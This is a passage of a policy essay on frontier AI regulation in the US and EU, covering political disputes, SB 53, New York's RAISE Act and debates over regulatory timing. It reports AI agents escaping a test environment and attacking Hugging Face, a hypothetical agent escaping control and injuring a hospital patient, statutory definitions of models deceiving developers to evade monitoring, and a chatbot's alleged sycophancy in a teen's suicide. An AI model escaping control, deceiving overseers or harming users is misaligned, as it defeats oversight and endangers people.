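Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the attack from Anthropic to the non-profits. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Krishnan wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. He also described effective altruists and safety groups as traditional allies of the left who were angry about their lost influence.

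Some AI safety groups have financial ties to each other and to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which funded the Center for AI Safety, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its safety policy. Legislators who hear from several of these groups should know that the groups are not wholly independent. But these ties do not show that the money produced the groups' opinions, since donors usually look for people who already agree with them. A critic would need stronger evidence, such as a group that changed its position after receiving a grant.

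Investors argue on both sides. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" when he defended it against Sacks, and disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Safety advocates say that Andreessen Horowitz opposes regulation because it wants to protect its holdings, and the firm does own stakes in companies that regulation could affect. If an investment were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit both Hoffman's defence of Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to regulation.

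The best support for Krishnan's remark about the left is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations report their training plans, safety test results and protections against model theft to the government. In the same order, he told federal agencies to combat algorithmic discrimination in hiring, housing and criminal justice, and to find ways of labelling AI-generated content. The order's opening lines listed bias and disinformation alongside risks to national security.

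Biden's officials saw his executive order on AI as a single plan for a technology that affected every department. Many Republicans regarded official work on bias and misinformation as a cover for censorship, and the order included such work alongside the government's first binding rule on frontier models. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another order that called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

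Biden did combine the two agendas, but that doesn't mean safety advocates planned it. Many of them were arguing with AI ethics researchers at the time over which harms deserved attention. The reporting duty had nothing to do with speech or discrimination, and Trump could have kept it while repealing the rest. The association has lasted anyway. When Amodei replied to the charge of regulatory capture, he also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's model less politically biased than most. Ball disagrees with Krishnan about where safety advocates belong politically. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he placed "doomers" closer to the right than to the left, because progressive critics of the technology companies don't believe those companies are about to build anything so powerful.

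### OpenAI's subpoenas

Safety advocates' belief that their opponents try to intimidate critics rests largely on what OpenAI did while SB 53 was before the legislature. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) recounts that in early August 2025 the company separately subpoenaed documents from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had three full-time employees and had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill, then accused OpenAI of using an unrelated lawsuit to frighten its critics.

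The lawsuit was Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which was trying to move from non-profit control to a more conventional business structure. Encode, which was not a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a routine step and said that process servers are often off-duty deputies. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

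Kwon published the subpoena's requests so that people could judge for themselves, and Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, a commentary hostile to the company, reproduces all nine. Several fit his explanation well, such as the one about donations from Musk or his companies. But another covers all of Encode's funding sources, and the seventh covers all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any that involved Musk. Kwon replied that lawyers always ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the scope down. That may be how litigators behave, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's private messages about a transparency bill for a suit over its corporate structure.

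Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, found other weaknesses in Kwon's account. Encode was not a party to the case, and its brief already disclosed who had funded it. Three other subpoenaed groups, the Midas Project, Eko and LASST, had filed no brief. All four had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had helped some of them in that campaign, so he was not neutral, but anyone can check these points in the court filings. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven non-profits received subpoenas. They include the San Francisco Foundation, which said its own interest in philanthropy had led it to criticise OpenAI.

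The demands were clearly broad, but people disagree about the intention behind them. The journalist Timothy Lee had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, but thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great", and called saying so "possibly a risk to my whole career". He did not allege a plan to silence anyone, but worried that power goes wrong through many small, borderline decisions that nobody challenges. Whatever OpenAI intended, the cost of hiring lawyers is much the same for a group of three people.

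OpenAI had reasoned about its critics much as Krishnan reasoned about safety groups. It saw several organisations making the same argument and suspected that someone was secretly funding them. Calvin says Musk has never funded or spoken to Encode. When asked about Musk's money, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project replied, "man I wish".

Safety advocates also commonly complain that opponents of state laws promise a federal one that never comes. OpenAI said in 2024 that such risks were a matter for the federal government. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to block state AI laws for ten years, and Amodei objected that the proposal offered no federal standard in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Congress is slow with most large bills, as Clark himself observed, so its inaction is weak evidence that anyone was lying. Ball is a clear counterexample to the complaint,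 because he did support SB 53 when it came.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Four months later, Anthropic gave safety advocates a reason to doubt a company's word. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic was to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

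The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives for the change is that one laboratory stopping alone does little good. The same problem led the signatories of the 2023 pause letter to ask all developers to halt together. Anthropic adds that a careful developer that stopped alone could no longer do research on the most advanced systems. In its announcement of the change, the company also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that no firm could achieve some of the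 strictest safeguards alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its serious competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Neither condition holds in a close race against careless rivals, the situation the company says it fears, so it would be free to carry on. It has replaced its earlier pledge with non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

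Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, initially disliked the revision but later came to accept it. They point out that the old pledge had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause first covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version it let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Many people had thought the pledge was firm, and the company had not corrected them. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could force a pause. They think an honest account of these constraints is better than a promise that nobody will keep. But they note that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework", and that if the problem is a lack of coordination, the company should be pressing harder for regulation.

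A pause would have been very expensive for Anthropic, whose revenue had grown sevenfold in nine months, so the company may have had commercial reasons for its decision. Its own explanation would have led to the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision which explanation is right. The decision still weakens the case for relying on voluntary commitments, because the company most closely identified with safety withdrew one when it became hard to keep.

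### The dispute with the Pentagon

That same week Anthropic refused to give up two other limits, which barred the use of Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The company had held a two-year, $200 million agreement with the US military since July 2025, but early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label restricts its dealings with military contractors, and officials normally apply it to firms with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Anthropic went to court.

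In some ways this was the familiar quarrel, with a company known for caution resisting an administration that wanted speed, and people who already disliked either party could take their usual side. Sacks had complained in October that Anthropic portrayed itself "as a foe of the Trump administration", though he denied targeting the company and noted that the White House had approved Claude for government use.

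The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about what a supplier may forbid its customer to do, not what the law should require of developers. Accelerationists had warned for years that the state would use safety as a pretext for controlling AI companies, and here the state was punishing one for being too careful. Safety advocates who wanted more government authority over developers ended up defending a developer's right to refuse the government. The Pentagon's supporters had a serious argument, that elected officials and not a contractor should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. That argument is hard to reconcile with the view Sacks later expressed, that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise. Ball had been the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan and worried that the military was adopting AI too slowly, but he condemned the treatment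 of Anthropic.

### Negative polarisation

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), published nine days after Sacks's post about Clark, Ball argued that AI policy was falling into negative polarisation, in which people take a position because the opposing group rejects it.

SB 53 shows how this distrust can build. Accelerationists who remember SB 1047 see the same senator and some of the same groups behind the new bill, and assume it is the first step towards something worse. Safety advocates see them fight a modest disclosure law, conclude that they would fight any law, and so see no point in making concessions. The accelerationists take this refusal as proof that their suspicions were right. By then, even people who would have accepted the terms of a compromise from anyone else see it as a victory for the other side.

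Ball was more concerned with what the two camps overlook. Safety advocates "obsess" about the accelerationists' super PACs, he wrote, while accelerationists worry about SB 53, which he considered mostly harmless and in many ways good. This leaves both groups little attention for the established interests that he believes usually drive politics. His interview with 80,000 Hours suggests a possible example. He imagines a future in which AI does most intellectual work but a human lawyer must still appear in court, and people in such positions grow rich from them. A profession that secured such a rule might affect how people use AI far more than a disclosure law for a few developers does, and neither camp would have a reason to notice.

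This account explains what people pay attention to better than it explains what they believe. Someone who fears extinction has good reason to care more about frontier models than about the privileges of lawyers, no matter who their opponents are. Not everyone judges an act by who committed it, either. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Zvi describes as no friend to safety advocates, read the subpoena Kwon had published and told Kwon that it did not support his claims.

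## What do the procedural rules now in law require?

Safety advocates call SB 53 a modest disclosure law, while many accelerationists suspect it is the first step towards licensing. Both descriptions depend on how its duties compare with the others a legislature could impose on a frontier developer.

### From disclosure to prohibition

None of these four duties restricts what a developer may build or release. The lightest is to publish a safety framework, which explains how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. The developer writes the framework itself, so it decides how much to promise. Incident reporting is more demanding because the company has to tell officials about failures it might prefer to hide. If the law also protects whistleblowers, employees can tell officials what the company left out. An audit goes further by letting an outsider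 check the company's account against its records.

A developer loses that freedom when the law requires approval before release. Such a requirement is a substantive limit because an official can refuse permission. An order to stop training a model, or to withdraw one from the market, is harsher for the company that receives it. But such an order affects only the model that raised concern, while an approval rule delays every model, so a developer might reasonably prefer the risk of an order. California has no standing power of this kind over AI models, though CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom signed an executive order in 2026 calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents.

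A single clause can make a procedural rule substantive. An audit becomes a form of approval if nobody may release a model without the auditor's certificate, as the June 2024 text of SB 1047 would have required. A duty on developers to follow their own frameworks can also enforce a substantive limit, if a developer has promised in its framework not to release certain models, but the developer chose that limit and can change it.

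### The expert report behind SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose principles for a better law. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June and summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

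The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the September hearing, traces several of the bill's provisions to the experts. They argued for disclosure by citing the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies also know more than anyone else about their own models, so the experts wanted them to share their risk assessments with policymakers and outside researchers. The experts also recommended mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, which SB 53 adopts almost unchanged. They pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and that an employee who reported this might have no protection under whistleblower rules that cover only illegal acts. SB 53 therefore also protects reports of a "specific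 and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

Legislators departed from the report in two important ways. The report had emphasised independent evaluation, but amendments in September 2025 removed the bill's requirement for audits from 2030. The experts had also warned against using company size to decide whom to regulate. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that they thought training computation might be the most attractive test. Legislators kept a compute threshold but added a revenue test, which they raised from $100 million to $500 million in the same amendments.

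The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations then quoted the report against the bill. They argued that small companies could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and described this argument as consistent with their position on SB 1047. The objection is sound, because a company's revenue is not a measure of what its model can do. The legislature more or less admitted this in SB 53, which says that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

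The experts also wanted a way to update the thresholds, or replace them with different measures, as the technology changed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. The final version only lets the state's Department of Technology recommend changes each year from 2027, and the legislature can ignore them. This was a real concession to anyone who had feared a regulator with open-ended powers under SB 1047, but it means the law may go out of date.

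### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Governor's Office described it as a set of "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). According to the enacted text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the same developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

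A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and protection of unreleased model weights. But the law does not specify how low a risk must be before a developer releases a model, or which tests the developer must run.

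When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. A "system card", the technical document that many companies already publish with a model, is enough if it contains the required information. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Any frontier developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

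Some of the gravest risks could arise before release, while a company is using a model for its own work. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The trade associations thought the reports too frequent and worried that criminals or foreign governments would try to steal them. The theft concern is fair, since the office collects accounts of several companies' most dangerous systems.

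All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
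- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that shows roughly how often incidents happen but doesn't name the companies.

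The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. In court, an employee must first show that reporting the danger probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The September amendments excluded contractors, so the new rules do not protect outside testers.

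Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the main part of SB 53. The penalties apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The original bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its entire text with California's. She and the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of its wording from SB 53. Hochul signed the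 original act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shares SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. A developer can therefore prepare much the same documents for New York and California. MultiState notes that neither state's act requires third-party audits and that New York's final act also lacks whistleblower protection.

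In other respects New York is stricter. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas in California it must describe how it "approaches" them. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which prevents it from gaining time by delaying its conclusion. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

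New York is also creating an office for these duties within its Department of Financial Services. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement there and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and must be renewed every two years. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Filing amounts to registration, because the act gives the office no criteria for judging a model and no express power to reject a complete statement.

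The office's power to make rules gives accelerationists a stronger reason to worry. The office can add requirements to report or publish information if it thinks they would promote safety and transparency. Because it is funded by fees and can extend developers' duties, it resembles the Frontier Model Division in the first draft of SB 1047, which alarmed the industry in 2024. But the Division could have written guidance on what safety protocols should contain, while the additional requirements described in the New York act are all about reporting or publishing information.

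### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also consider a model's test results, the size of its training data or its reach, such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models below the threshold. The California experts, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, admired the act's flexibility, which would partly address Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models.

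The provider of a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. An American developer has to describe how it reduces catastrophic risk and do what it has described. European law itself requires developers to reduce the risk, so a developer could breach it while following its own framework.

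These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers still do not need EU approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so the EU has adopted only one of the two substantive limits.

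### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer with revenue of $600 million in 2026 trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in California, New York and the EU early in 2027. An agent running on the model escapes the company's control and disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient is seriously injured. The company discovers all this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March. By then it has shut the agent down and nobody else is in danger. The company is over both American thresholds, and its training computation is 20 times the European threshold.

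| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the time of release | Publish a framework and a transparency report | Publish the same documents, file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks |
| After the incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March | Report to the new office by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | Report to the Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay |
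| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | 3 per cent of turnover ($18 million) or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under either state's law, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to warn a suitable authority if the agent were still running and putting other patients' lives at risk. If the company's revenue were $400 million, it would still have to file the same incident reports with both states, but it would not need a framework and could not be fined under either law for failing to file them.

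Neither state could use these laws to make the company withdraw the model, even after the injury, but the Commission could require withdrawal if it found it necessary.

### Costs and the charge of codifying existing practice

The trade associations complained that SB 53 would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers, but did not estimate them. For the biggest companies, the extra cost of publication is probably small. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many others already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. The quarterly summaries, the anonymous reporting channel and New York's fees are new expenses. The fees will depend on the size of the office the state decides to build.

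The associations also doubted that a company would know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. This objection is weak, since a developer can file what it knows and amend the report later. They had a stronger objection to a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork error", and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. However, $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Even the maximum is less than 15 hours' revenue for the $600 million company in the example, so a developer with a strong commercial reason to break the law might do so and pay the fine.

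SB 53 makes large developers' safety commitments enforceable, even if the leading companies already do most of what it requires. A large developer that promises a test in its framework and then skips it to meet a launch date breaks the law, and lying about having done the test is a second violation. An accelerationist can still call the law paperwork that makes nobody safer, and a safety advocate can say that the industry has written its own rules. Anthropic replied that without a law, companies under competitive pressure might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

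This reply works only against quiet retreats. A large developer can weaken its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore let a company openly abandon a pledge like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Having to publish the change may deter some companies, and it at least lets legislators see that a voluntary promise has gone. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises, without setting a minimum standard, also gives them a reason to promise less. They can easily write a framework that is very hard to violate by filling it with phrases such as "where appropriate".

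Most evidence about the quality of what companies publish predates the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that model cards varied widely in detail, so some models could look safer than others only because their developers had written more. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge SB 53 and predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor.

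### The case against OpenAI

California's most prominent action against a frontier developer relies on much older law. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and said he was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

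The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The definitions in SB 53 may explain why. Losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the known damage at Hugging Face was to computer security. The incident might still count if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring, but lawyers could dispute whether that happened and whether it materially increased catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill did not limit all these categories to events that caused actual harm, but legislators narrowed them in September 2025 to satisfy opponents.

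Any deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also depends on how closely the company watches its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A company that monitors its models carefully will find more to report than one that doesn't, and SB 53 does not expressly require monitoring. OpenAI has since asked California to close this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

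Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty. SB 53 allows such a suit because its duties add to those under other laws. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

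Many opponents of SB 1047 had argued that the state should take legal action over harm and not regulate how models are developed, and a nuisance suit after an attack is close to what they asked for. The drawback for developers is that to avoid being a public nuisance, they have to guess what a judge will later think they should have done, whereas SB 53 specifies which documents they must publish and how many days they have to report an incident.

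## Why does the dispute turn on how many rules to lock in now?

Dean Ball supported SB 53 but opposes most other proposals for regulating frontier AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded five days before Newsom signed the bill, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 per cent or more. He thought it obvious that people might use AI to cause a catastrophe, and unlikely but possible that a model would turn on humanity by itself. Many safety advocates with similar views conclude that governments should act soon, but Ball thinks they should take small steps now and put off the ambitious ones, because a mistaken law may be very hard to undo.

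### The case for waiting

Ball's main premise is that "regulation invites path dependency". Once a law exists, companies organise their work around it, lawyers and officials build careers on it, and other legislators copy its definitions. For example, Biden's executive order used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The order lasted less than 15 months, but the threshold reappeared in SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

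Path dependency does little harm if the first choice is a good one, but Ball doubts that it will be, because nobody yet knows what form AI will take. His example is continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills after release. Developers might achieve something like it by giving a model an enormous context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once). The model itself would not change, so the rules for it might not need to change much either. Or developers might find a way for a model to keep adjusting its own weights as it works, and then tests before release would reveal much less about what the model could do six months later. Ball does not want a law that assumes either outcome.

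Ball is just as unsure about open-weight models. He first took up AI policy to defend them because he feared that a few companies would otherwise become too powerful. A law that suppressed open models to prevent misuse could therefore help concentrate power in those companies. Yet he admits that open models might turn out to be "terrible". Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, summarises Ball's fear as regulation that addresses the wrong problem, with the wrong tools, through the wrong institutions.

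Ball thinks compute thresholds are the wrong tool and expects that "we'll kick ourselves for having used them". Thresholds looked more promising when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, this took scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments could see who was doing it. They could also predict roughly how capable the resulting model would be. Those predictions become less reliable as developers turn to other methods. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before they answer, and a threshold for training computation doesn't count the computation they use to do so.

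Ball thinks a central regulator, like the one in the first draft of SB 1047, would be the wrong institution. Suppose a state sets up an office to guard against AI-assisted pandemics, and AI then begins to threaten teachers' jobs. Teachers' unions would have a strong incentive to press the office to keep AI out of classrooms. Ball expects actors and therapists to do the same, and points out that Nevada and Illinois have already barred chatbots from providing mental health care. But those two states acted without a frontier AI regulator, so professions can evidently get protection without one. His worry is therefore a good reason to keep a safety office's powers narrow, though a weaker reason to oppose creating one.

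He also expects advanced AI to transform government, and asks why anyone would adapt ageing institutions to govern AI when better ones may soon be possible. This is his weakest argument, because better institutions may always be a few years away and the argument could justify waiting indefinitely.

### The death of Adam Raine

Ball's most troubling example of a harm that policymakers missed is the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100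 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*).

Ball discussed the lawsuit in *For All Issues So Triable*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He saw sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, as one of the main issues. He wrote that the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law (SB 205), SB 1047 and SB 53 do not mention it, despite the enormous effort that went into each. Researchers had better methods for measuring whether a model could help make a bioweapon than for deciding how it should respond to a troubled teenager. He included his own writing in this criticism.

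A court can deal with a harm that no legislator predicted, because negligence law does not list every way of being careless. A month after the suit, Ball noted that OpenAI was already introducing parental controls. He contrasted this with social media companies, which for years refused to make similar changes and which US law largely shields from liability for their users' posts.

The Raine case shows that experts can overlook a serious harm, but it doesn't show that the harms they did foresee are imaginary or that courts could deal with a catastrophe. Ball concedes that lawsuits work badly when the possible damages far exceed what a company owns. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to reduce the risk further. He calls this the "canonical argument for regulation". The case therefore supports leaving unforeseen everyday harms to the courts, but it is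 a poor guide to the risks that worry safety advocates most.

It also offers some support for a disclosure rule that does not depend on predicting particular harms. Ball wants companies to publish how they intend a model to behave and how often it behaves that way. Such a rule could have exposed a sycophancy problem even if no legislator had heard of it.

### The case for acting early

Wiblin first replied to Ball that a law passed at the last moment may come too late, because legislators have to agree on a text and officials then have to hire staff and learn the work. He argued that starting early would let them see how the rules work in practice and revise them each year, as a software company revises a product. He also doubted that the situation would ever be clear enough for someone who wanted to wait, since AI keeps changing.

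The comparison with software is too optimistic, because a company can replace a bad release within days, while a legislature needs a new majority to amend a bad law. Wiblin acknowledged that governments tend to pass rules and then neglect them. Colorado, however, keeps postponing SB 205, and Ball complains that this is because nobody can say what the law requires of a business. That is a fair criticism of how legislators wrote the law, but the delays also suggest that a premature rule is not always permanent.

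Wiblin then asked why Ball would bet his own money on his expectations about AI but not base policy on them. He compared this to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for himself. Ball answered that he distrusts his own intuitions, and that being 60 or 70 per cent confident is not enough to impose a policy on millions of people. But a legislature that does nothing also exposes millions of people to a risk. Wiblin puts the probability of catastrophic loss of control at around 10 per cent. Someone who shared that estimate could think a catastrophe unlikely and still want precautions, as long as they were not too burdensome.

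Developers can face government control even without a law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, companies already face a substantive limit that they cannot look up. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. ARI makes these claims in support of its own legislative plans, but the argument for early rules has also spread to less likely groups. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, now calls the risks from frontier models "very much real" and says that complexity is no excuse for inaction.

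### Ball's exception and his change of mind

Ball thinks governments should act early when they understand both the threat and the remedy. His example is quantum computing. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, and they have designed algorithms to resist such an attack. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but the US government has already adopted standards for these kinds of algorithms, and Apple uses them in its messaging service.

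Ball puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same category, though their problems are less clearly defined. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can monitor for new pathogens. These measures would be useful whatever form AI takes, and monitoring would also help against natural epidemics. Loss of control over an AI system fails his test, because experts disagree about how it would happen and what would prevent it. Safety advocates could reply that poor understanding of a risk does not make it smaller.

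Ball's change of position shows how new evidence can affect the argument about timing. He began writing against SB 1047 almost as soon as its text appeared in February 2024. By the end of August he thought there was a plausible case for it, but he still disliked its compute threshold, considered its liability provisions premature and doubted that anyone knew enough about the risks. After the veto he wrote in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional, that the bill had tried to do too much and that people had barely discussed some of its major provisions, such as the identity checks on data-centre customers.

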